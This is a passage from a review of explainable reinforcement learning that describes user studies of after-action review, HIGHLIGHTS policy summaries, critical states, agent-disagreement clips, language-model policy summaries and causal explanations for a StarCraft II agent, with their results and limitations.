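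Participants earned half a point for locating a flaw and another half for describing it correctly. Recall is a person's total points divided by ten, the number of flaws, and precision is the same total divided by the number of reports the person made. Suppose someone makes 12 reports, locates and correctly describes two flaws, and locates a third without describing it. The total is 2.5, so recall is 0.25 and precision is about 0.21. Reporting the same flaw twice earns no extra points and lowers precision.

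| Average per person | AAR/AI | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | < .0001 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 | < .0001 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 | .046 |

People who used AAR/AI found nearly three times as large a share of the flaws (recall) as the comparison group. They also made more than twice as many reports. Their precision was higher too, whereas simply reporting everything should have lowered it, but the evidence for this increase is much weaker than for the gain in recall. More people in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group found each of the ten flaws, including one that nobody in the comparison group found.

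Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but this figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The recall figures give a better idea of the benefit. They also show that the task remained hard, since people using AAR/AI still missed more than three quarters of the flaws, even though the researchers had enlarged most of them.

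Frandzel also reports that the review made people more consistent. The number of problem reports did vary slightly less within the AAR/AI group. Recall had a larger standard deviation in that group (0.160 against 0.105), but it varied less relative to the average.

Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from the procedure, but the experiment does not show which part of it helped. Having to finish each row may have stopped people from skipping parts of the tree, and the extra questions may have made them think harder about what they saw. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. Perhaps an instruction to take longer and check every row would have worked nearly as well.

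Both groups made predictions, so prediction cannot explain the difference between them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that predicting helps, though the team considered it central to keeping users active. Participants in the 124-person study also predicted each move before seeing any explanation, and their predictions did not improve, so prediction alone is probably not enough.

### When only the explanation varies

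Alan Fern, who led the Oregon State team, told Frandzel that the result was somewhat surprising and showed that good tools are "only part of the story". The result also makes experiments that vary only the explanation harder to interpret, because they measure the explanation together with whatever method people improvise for using it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a typical design, in which 70 people either received explanations or did not, and the researchers hypothesized that the explanations would help them recognize why an agent had failed.

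Khanna's comparison group found about 8% of the agent's flaws using the search tree, while people who used AAR/AI with the same tree found 23%. A poor result in a user study may therefore mean that the explanation lacks useful information, or that people had no good way to find it. The ranking of two explanations could also change with the procedure, since a systematic search probably helps people more with a dense display than with a simple one.

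Positive results need similar caution. If people with an explanation also receive more training or spend longer on the task, some of their advantage may come from the extra training or time. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing four groups, given an explanation, a review procedure, both or neither. Khanna and colleagues gave every group the tree, so they could not measure what it contributed, but their task would have made little sense without it because the flaws were in the tree.

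The experiment only partly shows whether explanations help people anticipate an agent's behavior, because Khanna and colleagues scored participants on the flaws they found, not on how well they predicted the agent's moves or results. An operator who knows that the agent predicts damaged bases will recover has good reason to distrust it when a base is nearly destroyed. But the operator still has to work out which decisions the flaw will affect, and the experiment did not test whether participants could do that.

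A structured review also takes time, since participants could spend up to 40 minutes on one decision and a game can have 40 decisions. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) adapted AAR/AI to assess whole games instead of single decisions. Ten people ranked six agents that played a generalized form of tic-tac-toe. All ten used the review, so the study adds no evidence about how much it helps. Another team used after-action training with StarCraft II.

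Khanna and colleagues had chosen the two decisions because they knew that the trees contained flaws. A real user would have to find such decisions without help. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added a timeline of base health, troop numbers and predicted chances of winning, so that users could look for sudden changes before opening a tree. In their example, the agent's predictions begin to swing wildly at decision 13. The tree for that decision contains two purchases that differ by a single marine building, one with a 98.7% chance of winning and the other with 0.5%. However, the user in this example is imaginary, and users with the timeline must still choose which decisions to inspect, even though they know the least about where the agent goes wrong.

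## Summaries of a whole policy

People who used the Tug of War display still had to choose which decisions to inspect. Any user of an agent has this problem, since nobody can watch it in every state it might encounter. A policy summary is a global explanation made up of a few situations or clips that show the agent's actions. Its designer has to choose ones that convey the agent's overall behavior.

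Watching an agent from the start is a poor way to understand its policy. Someone who follows a self-driving car may spend an hour looking at a traffic jam and stop paying attention before anything interesting happens. Performance figures don't help much either. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) points out that a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it cannot handle.

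### Five clips from fifty games

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the moments when the agent's choice matters most, much as sports scouts compile videos of a player's best moments. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent has three actions. In one state, their Q-values are 10, 9 and −20, and the importance is 30 because the third action would be a disaster. In another state, the Q-values are 10, 9 and 8, and the importance is only 2 because all three actions have similar expected returns.

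The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays. With the settings used in the first experiments, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulated game and keep its 40 most recent states in memory.
2. Calculate the importance of the current state.
3. Select the state if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state is more important than the least important one selected so far. If the summary is full, drop the clip of that least important state.
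4. Let the agent play for ten more steps, then save the 40 states in memory as a clip. The clip shows 29 states before the selected one and ten after it.
5. Ignore new candidates until 50 states have passed, so that clips do not overlap.
6. Continue until the agent has played 50 games.

This takes little memory, but it doesn't always find the five most important moments. If the algorithm selects a state with an importance of 20, it will ignore one with an importance of 30 that comes 25 steps later.

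The most important states may also look nearly the same. Amir and Amir therefore made a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose a five-clip summary has four clips of ghosts cornering Ms. Pac-Man, with importance scores from 26 to 30, and one of her reaching a power pellet, with a score of 12. The agent then meets another ghost scene that scores 29. The original algorithm would drop the power pellet clip to make room, but HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would keep it because the new scene is compared only with the ghost clip it most resembles.

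The formula works less well for agents with many actions. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine, and some of them have the same effect. An agent may almost never try certain actions, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) therefore used the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. With this measure, both states in the example above score 1, so a state with one disastrous action and two good ones no longer stands out.

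### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent would play for them. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people made these choices using HIGHLIGHTS summaries, five random clips, or the first five clips of the agent's play. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The first five clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because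 the strongest took more risks early on.

In the second experiment, 48 other people compared agents using summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, summaries from its diversity variant and random clips. They did better with either kind of HIGHLIGHTS summary than with random clips. They also did better with the variant than with the original on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. The variant's summary of the weakest agent included a clip of a ghost catching Ms. Pac-Man, which participants often mentioned when explaining their choice.

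People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

These experiments are good evidence that well-chosen clips help people judge which of two agents performs better. They don't show that the clips help people predict an agent's next move or recognize when it will fail. Participants could also judge the agents by their own idea of good play, which would be harder in a less familiar task.

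### Critical states and when to take over

At Berkeley, Huang and colleagues developed a similar method for people who supervise a robot and can take control from it. The method identifies critical states, in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions over the rest. One way to find them is to subtract the average Q-value in a state from the best one and count the state as critical if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. The gap is about 10.3 for Q-values of 10, 9 and −20, which average about −0.3, but only 1 for Q-values of 10, 9 and 8.

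The other way to identify critical states uses the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. A state counts as critical when the entropy is low. This works only if the agent acts almost at random when the choice doesn't matter, so the researchers used a training method that rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for scoring points. They still found Q-values more reliable in practice.

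The user first checks the critical states for mistakes. The car may treat braking at an empty crosswalk as essential, or its critical states may omit red lights. If nothing looks wrong, the user lets the car drive and watches for situations that seem critical to a person. In each one, the user should trust the car if the situation resembles those it treated as critical and handled correctly, and otherwise take over.

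The researchers tested whether people could follow this reasoning by showing 72 participants either a set of Pong states with at most one planted error or only the policy's 95% win rate. A wrong action in a critical state significantly reduced trust, but omitting a critical state or including a needless one had no significant effect on ratings. Nearly half of the participants who saw a flawless set still wanted to take over at a critical moment. People readily noticed a bad action but inferred little from a missing state, although the method depends on that inference.

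A second study, with 60 people, used two policies for steering a car on a simulated highway. Policy A crashed once every 700 time steps on average. Policy B, which had less training, crashed once every 640 and failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle. For each policy, the researchers collected 10,000 time steps, grouped the most critical 10% into ten clusters, and took the most critical state from each cluster. One group of participants saw these states, another saw ten random ones, and a third watched a minute of driving.

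Everyone then said whether they would take control in particular situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take over from B than from A (p = .001), while the other two groups showed no such difference. Their direct ratings of trust pointed the same way, but the evidence was weak. Deciding whether to take control is closer to the operator's problem than choosing a Pac-Man player. However, the main test combined seven critical situations, so it doesn't show whether people would take over in the ones that B handled badly.

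The paper on critical states lists DARPA and Intel among its funders. It doesn't mention the XAI program, but Berkeley's project for the program included research on critical states. Researchers at the Hebrew University and the Technion in Israel developed HIGHLIGHTS, and their paper lists no funders.

### What importance leaves out

The main weakness of both methods is that they depend on the agent's own estimates. Suppose an agent estimates the values of three actions at 10, 9 and 8, but the first leads to disaster and has a true value of −20. HIGHLIGHTS gives this state an importance of 2 and will probably leave it out, even though the agent is about to take the disastrous action. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognize the states that people would consider important.

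The clips also come from games that the agent played from the usual starting positions. The Amidar agent played well from those positions but failed when researchers filled in a single line segment. A summary of its ordinary games could not have included that failure, however well the algorithm chose the clips.

Summaries leave out most routine behavior too. The algorithm picks five clips of 40 states each, or 200 states from 50 games, because they are unusual. A summary of a self-driving car might show it braking for a pedestrian and overtaking a truck, but not that it spends most of its time too close to the car in front. Viewers also cannot tell how often each situation occurs. Amir and Amir found that some participants based their choice on one event, and they suggest that summaries should convey how likely each situation is.

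Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried to cover more of an agent's behavior. At SRI International, a research institute in California, they used several criteria to select clips from the agent's history. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes three of them:

- Frequency: situations that the agent meets very often or very rarely.
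- Confidence: situations in which the agent strongly prefers an action, which may show what it can do, and those in which it is indecisive, which may show its limits.
- Value: states that the agent rates higher or lower than the states around them.

Clips of frequent situations restore some of the agent's routine behavior to the summary, and clips of indecision may reveal where it needs more training. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether people could correctly judge different agents' abilities and limitations from such clips, and concluded that using a variety of criteria to choose the clips was crucial. But confidence and value still come from the agent's own estimates, so an agent that is confidently wrong will look capable unless the clip shows the mistake.

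### Fitting the summary to the viewer

A summary can also be designed around how the viewer will use it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, considered two ways a person might generalize from examples. The person might recall a similar situation and expect the same action, which resembles imitation learning. Or they might infer the agent's goals and then predict which actions would achieve them, which resembles inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from behavior. For each, the researchers built a computer model of the viewer and chose the examples from which that model could best reconstruct the policy.

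Which examples best summarize a policy depends heavily on the model of how viewers learn from them. In one test, an agent moved around a grid whose colored tiles were worth between −100 and 100 points. Given examples chosen for a viewer who infers rewards, a model of such a viewer correctly predicted all nine test actions, while a model of a viewer who looks for similar situations predicted only one from the same examples.

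The researchers then gave the summaries to 147 people and asked them to predict nine of the agent's actions. Some saw the grid, while others saw a simulated treatment problem in which an agent chose among four drug combinations based on six blood measurements.

| Task | Examples chosen for matching similar cases | Examples chosen for inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
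| Grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

The difference on the treatment problem was significant (p < .001). There, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases, so the better summary matched how most of them said they reasoned. On the grid, people's approaches varied, and the choice of summary made no difference. The 20 people who described inferring the agent's goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described matching similar cases. Participants were not randomly assigned to a way of reasoning, so those who inferred the goals may have just paid more attention.

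Lage and colleagues asked people to predict the agent's choices, which few studies of policy summaries do. People did better than chance, but even with the better examples they predicted fewer than half of the treatments correctly. The study did not test HIGHLIGHTS-style examples, so it does not show whether modeling the viewer works better than choosing important states. Awards from Google and J.P. Morgan supported the work.

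### Adding saliency maps or reward bars

Clips show what an agent does but not why. Two studies therefore combined them with local explanations.

Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to the clips. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one rewarded with ordinary points, one rewarded only for power pellets, and one given an extra penalty for being caught. They randomly assigned 133 people to four groups, which saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. Participants named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents. The object scores below are totals across the three agents, with points added for relevant objects and subtracted for irrelevant ones.

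| Clips | Saliency maps | Better player chosen | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores both with and without maps, but it significantly improved the choice of player only among people without maps. Adding maps brought no significant improvement, and among people who saw random clips, the maps seem, if anything, to have lowered the object score.

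The maps may have improved participants' written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = .088), mainly because more people with maps noticed that the agents relied on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. But most participants never mentioned the maps when justifying their answers. Although an agent whose saliency was spread over the screen had not yet learned what to ignore, some people in pilot tests thought it must be good because it considered more information.

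Any test of a local explanation involves choosing which decisions to explain. Anderson and colleagues, for example, selected the 14 decisions in their study of reward bars. Results from Huber's team suggest that this choice can affect people's understanding more than the explanation being tested, so a method that looks useful on carefully chosen decisions may do worse on ordinary ones.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used the same four-group design, with reward bars in place of saliency maps. One study had 127 participants and used a highway-driving game, and the other had 159 participants and used Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and staying in the right lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it prioritized neither.

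Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. Overall, showing both was not significantly better than showing bars on randomly chosen states. The combination scored highest for an agent with two similar priorities, which received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw the combination were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars on random states. The margins of error overlap considerably, and the researchers picked out this case after seeing the results.

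The task strongly favored the bars because it asked people to rank types of reward, and the bars showed a number for each type. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which were the source of the bars. The agents learned these values with HRA, the method that gave badly wrong estimates in Cliffworld. The bars could still show an agent's priorities correctly, since the agent used these values to choose its actions, but the study did not test whether the values accurately predicted future reward.

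### Clips of two agents disagreeing

Separate summaries are not ideal for comparing two agents. Two good drivers may consider the same emergencies important and handle them the same way, so their summaries will look alike even if they otherwise drive quite differently. Amitai and Amir (2022) addressed this in *I Don't Think So* with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS.

The algorithm compares two agents by letting one play and checking at every step what the other would do in the same state. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps in a copy of the game. The algorithm saves both continuations and resumes the original game. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

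Many disagreements are trivial, such as whether to pass a car on the left or the right. To find the ones that matter, the algorithm compares the states in which the two continuations end. It puts both agents' values on a scale from 0 to 1, adds them for each end state, and takes the difference between the totals as the disagreement's importance. If the agents rate one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1.0. If both continuations end in the same state, the importance is zero. Using both agents' estimates offers some protection against one agent's error, but not against an error they share.

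In the first study, 74 people chose the better player from pairs of agents that played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The strongest agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the strongest agent was indecisive, probably because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

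In the second study, 45 people judged which of two highway-driving agents showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. For one of the two pairs of agents, they did significantly better with summaries of disagreements than with HIGHLIGHTS summaries (p = .014), largely because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to contain only clips from the bottom lane. With so few clips, a single unrepresentative one can give people the wrong idea of an agent.

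Disagreements are also less clear when actions are continuous, since two agents will almost never turn the wheel by exactly the same amount. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes selecting situations by how far the two agents' behavior diverges.

### State machines and written summaries

Another way to describe a whole policy is to convert it into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and a table of rules for moving between them. In an invented example for Pong, the paddle stays still in state 1. If the ball approaches from above, the machine moves to state 2, in which the paddle goes up until it is level with the ball. Someone with the full table can work out every action.

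Anurag Koul and Alan Fern of Oregon State, with Sam Greydanus, by then at Google Brain, extracted finite state machines from trained agents in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2019). They inserted small networks that compressed each observation and each state of the agent's continuous-valued memory into a short code, recorded which codes followed which, and merged states that had the same effect. For Pong, three memory states and ten kinds of observation were enough for perfect play. Unlike a set of clips, the machine includes routine behavior. But its states have no names, so someone has to look at the matching screens to work out what each one means. A more complex policy may also need a table too large to read.

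In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to describe policies in ordinary English. A program first turned everything the agent saw and did over 50 episodes into text, and the model then described the patterns it found. They tested the method on seven agents in small grid worlds, including three that had to find a key and unlock a door. For each agent, they generated ten summaries and selected one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

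Summaries written by a language model address two weaknesses of clips. The model reads whole episodes, so it can describe routine behavior and how often something happens, and the method doesn't use the agent's Q-values. One summary described an agent with a narrow field of view that moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned right. A viewer would have to notice this pattern across several clips. Written summaries might also suit agents with nothing to film, such as personal assistants. Like clips, however, they cover only situations the agent has encountered, and the method needs a program that can describe those situations accurately.

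Six graduate students who worked on RL watched two minutes of each agent's play and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students judged 82% of the generated points correct. Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented content was minimal. But a reader cannot tell which points make up the other 18%. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, and some of the rejected points may have been true of episodes the students hadn't seen.

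In the user study, 192 people watched two minutes of an agent's play and then compared a written summary with a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. They rated the written summary higher on every question, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior. Each person then received either a written or a video summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary for any of the three agents, although people who read the text were significantly more confident for the agent with the narrow field of view (p = .0008).

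Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent behaved as it did. One wrote that it revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model had access only to a record of the agent's observations and actions, not to its code or neural network, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on behavior. A fluent summary can make such guesses sound like facts about how the agent works, and a user who believes them may be surprised when the agent behaves differently in a new situation.

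## Causal models that answer why and why not in StarCraft II

Clips and summaries of an agent's past play cannot fully explain why it did not do something else. Madumal and colleagues proposed answering such questions with a causal model, a graph of variables with equations that specify how a change in one alters the others. They built one for an agent that plays StarCraft II, used it to produce short written answers, and tested the answers on 120 people. A University of Melbourne scholarship and the Australian Research Council funded the work.

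### Why one thing rather than another

Tim Miller, a member of the team, had already studied what people want from such answers. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), he draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", where Q is what they expected but often leave unstated. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

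A "why" question is easier to answer when you know which alternative the user has in mind. Suppose a program labels a picture "crow" and a user asks why it did not choose "magpie". The beak, feathers and feet are reasons for choosing "crow", but a magpie has them too. A good answer mentions only what differs, such as the magpie's white coloring. Miller takes this rule, the difference condition, from the philosopher Peter Lipton. An answer that follows it can be much shorter than a full list of causes, and it addresses what the user doesn't understand.

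Reward bars also let people compare two actions, but they show only how much reward the agent expects from each, not how the action would produce that reward. Few methods of the period both offered contrastive explanations and reported evidence from users. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Puiutta and Veith (2020), found three such methods, including the one by Madumal's team.

### Causes written as equations

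The method builds on structural causal models, which *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) uses to define what it means for one event to cause another. In these models, exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables.

Halpern and Pearl give the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. The dryness of the wood is exogenous. If the wood is dry, the equation for the fire is:

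Fire = 1 if Lightning = 1 or Match = 1, and 0 otherwise

Setting Lightning to 0 and solving the equations again shows what would have happened without the lightning. The forest still burns if the arsonist lit the match. The equations work in only one direction, like assignments in a computer program, so putting out the fire, which sets Fire to 0, doesn't change whether lightning struck.

Halpern and Pearl emphasize that a causal claim is true only relative to a particular model. They consider this an advantage because people can then argue about which model represents the world better. In a model that explains an agent, whoever chooses the variables also decides which causes an explanation can mention.

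### Adding actions to the graph

Madumal and colleagues extended structural causal models by attaching an action to each edge of the graph. They call the result an action influence model. A variable now has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The size of the agent's army, for example, depends on its supply depots and barracks only when it trains marines:

Army size ← F(depots, barracks), if the action is "train marines"

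The StarCraft II graph has nine variables. Three count the agent's workers, supply depots and barracks, and three describe the size, health and location of its army. The others are the enemy's location and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines or attack. The two variables for destroyed units and buildings have no outgoing edges and represent the agent's goals in the model.

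The researchers drew the graph by hand and used regression to learn the equations. During training, the software records each state, the action the agent took, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of these records and updates only the equations for the action in each record. For example, it uses a record of the agent building a depot to update the equation for depots, but not the one for army size. Madumal and colleagues argue that rough equations are good enough for explanations, and that specifying the direction of causation by hand is much easier than learning a full model of the game.

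To explain an action, the software starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the edges to the goals. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first variable, the goals, and the variables immediately before the goals.

### One depot instead of three

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and an army of 22. It has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It now builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build barracks.

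1. The software finds the chain for the action the agent took: depots → army size → destroyed units and buildings.
2. It finds the chain for the alternative: barracks → army size → destroyed units and buildings.
3. It estimates the values at which building barracks would have been the better choice. Only the number of depots differs, with three instead of one.
4. It leaves out everything that is the same in both cases and puts the rest into a sentence template.

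The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it brings more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the figures one and three. It also omits army size, because this is 22 in both cases. As a result, someone who doesn't know the game cannot tell how a depot helps to destroy a building. The number of depots limits how many marines a player can have. Participants in the study also saw a picture of the relevant part of the graph, which could show them this connection.

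The source of the figure of three depots is unclear. By the paper's definition, the software simulates only the variables that building barracks affects, and depots are not among them. The figure presumably comes from the equation for depots, whose only input is the number of workers. If that equation were, say, depots = 0.6 + 0.2 × workers, then 12 workers would give three depots. But an agent with one depot that builds another has two, so the equation doesn't give the effect of this particular action. Its result is closer to the number of depots the agent typically had after building one at this stage of its training games. Madumal and colleagues describe such values as optimal, which is true only if the agent usually built the right number.

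### Predicting the agent by computer

Before testing the explanations on people, the researchers checked whether the equations could predict the agent's actions. For each equation, a program compared the variable's current value with the value the equation gave, then predicted the action tied to the variable with the largest gap. In the example, the gap for depots is two, so the program would predict building a depot unless another gap was larger. This rule assumes the agent always acts to correct the biggest shortfall.

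With linear regression, the program predicted 94.7% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II. On five standard test problems, accuracy was lower, ranging from 83.8% for balancing a pole on a cart to 56.9% for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. The robot's actions are continuous, but the method requires a finite list of actions. Neural networks did little better than linear regression on most of the problems.

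These figures lack a simple baseline for comparison, such as always predicting the agent's most common action. With only four actions available in StarCraft II, that baseline might already be fairly accurate.

### The study with 120 people

The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 30 to each of four groups. One group received the causal explanations described above, and a second received a more detailed version whose graph also included lower-level actions. The third received relevant-variable explanations, an older type that identifies which variable an action is likely to increase. The fourth saw only video of the game.

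Participants first learned to recognize the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute game, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent did or did not take each action. Finally, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these, the agent's behavior followed a causal chain they had already seen, but with different values. The other four required them to combine chains from different clips.

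A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16, nearly as much as the average participant who received no explanations. Madumal and colleagues also recalculated the scores with no points for "I don't know", which gives the share of predictions that were correct.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
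|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The two sets of scores are so similar that only about six of the 960 answers can have been "I don't know". The generous scoring therefore barely changed the result.

People given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanations (p = .006) and those given relevant-variable explanations (p = .034). The paper's text assigns these p-values to the wrong pairs, but its table must be correct because the groups were the same size, so the larger difference must have the smaller p-value. People given causal explanations scored an average of 2.4 points higher than those given none, or about one more correct prediction in eight, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.5 to 4.3 points.

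The detailed version was neither significantly better than no explanation (p = .097) nor significantly worse than the simpler causal version (p = .735). The extra detail may have distracted people, but the study was too small to show this.

This is one of the clearer cases in which explanations improved people's predictions of an agent's actions. Participants did slightly worse on the four new kinds of situations, which are closest to what an operator would face. The published comparisons between groups use the total score. All the clips showed one agent playing the game. People who asked more questions did not score significantly higher, but this is hard to interpret because confused people may ask more.

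Participants rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficiency of detail. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, even though their predictions did, so those ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either. The researchers suggest that building trust may require more interaction. They also raise the possibility that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case explanations that raised trust would have misled people. Druce and colleagues later provided more interaction by having people play StarCraft II with an AI helper and causal explanations.

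### The game's causes and the agent's reasons

The graph describes how StarCraft II works. Barracks allow a player to train marines, and marines can destroy buildings, whichever agent is playing. Participants may therefore have predicted better because they learned about the game rather than about the agent. A group that studied the graph as a guide to the game, without any questions about the agent, would have helped to separate these effects.

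The team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment, so they can show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the equation for depots also reflects the agent's habits. But people who knew the game supplied the graph, and the method doesn't check it against the neural network that chooses the actions.

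For a competent agent, a good reason for an action and the agent's actual reason will often lead to the same prediction. They lead to different predictions when an agent does the right thing for the wrong reason, like the Amidar agent that only seemed to dodge its enemies. An accurate causal model of Amidar would show that touching an enemy ends the episode, and an explanation based on that model would wrongly credit the agent with avoiding danger.

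*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) instead models the calculation that produces the policy. Its variables are the features of the state, the rewards, the probabilities of reaching each next state, and the estimated values. To test whether a reward caused an action, the method changes the reward and checks whether the calculation would still select that action. This gives the agent's own reasons only if the agent computes its policy from known rewards and probabilities. A model-free agent does not, so the method can only approximate its reasoning. People in the study preferred the causal explanations to those from earlier methods, but this is weaker evidence than better predictions of the agent's actions would be.

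The small size of the StarCraft II problem also limits what the original study can show. Users could ask about only four actions, and the answers could mention only nine variables. The model cannot be used to explain why the army took a particular route or attacked one building before another. The researchers also list their assumption of linear relationships as a limitation. They could make this assumption partly because there were so few variables.

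### Copying the policy and naming the next step

While preparing the follow-up, the team studied how people explain an agent's behavior. Thirty participants watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations of what the agents would do. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by something the agent would do later. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

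Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. A storm leaves water that freezes overnight, for example, and someone slips on the ice and has an accident. The new method looks for the later action that the current one makes possible, which the researchers call the distal action. It has three parts:

- A decision tree, trained to copy the agent's choices, gives the conditions under which the agent takes each action.
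- A neural network predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions.
- The hand-drawn causal graph supplies the goals and removes variables that have no causal link to the action.

The tree's answer to the question about barracks describes where the agent's choice would change, whereas the original method described what the agent was short of. In one example, the tree selects a supply depot if the army has at most five units and there are more than two barracks. The agent has three barracks. When the software lowers this number to just below two, the tree selects barracks instead, so the answer is that the agent already has enough barracks.

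The tree also predicts the agent's actions more accurately than the equations did:

| Problem | Equations (linear regression) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 83.8% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The researchers limited the number of leaves in the tree to the number of actions the agent had, so the StarCraft II tree had at most four. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions therefore reproduced 97.4% of the agent's choices. The policy must have been fairly simple, at least in ordinary play, and people may find it much easier to predict than the policies they most need explained. A tree that copies an agent in familiar situations can also differ from it in new ones.

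Ninety people tested the method in three StarCraft II scenarios. The agent tried to destroy an enemy base in the first and rescued a missing unit in the second, and participants predicted its next action in both. In the third, they worked with the agent to construct a series of buildings and chose their own next action. Everyone took part in all three scenarios and received a different type of explanation in each, so 30 people saw each combination of scenario and explanation type. Each combination had four questions.

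| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
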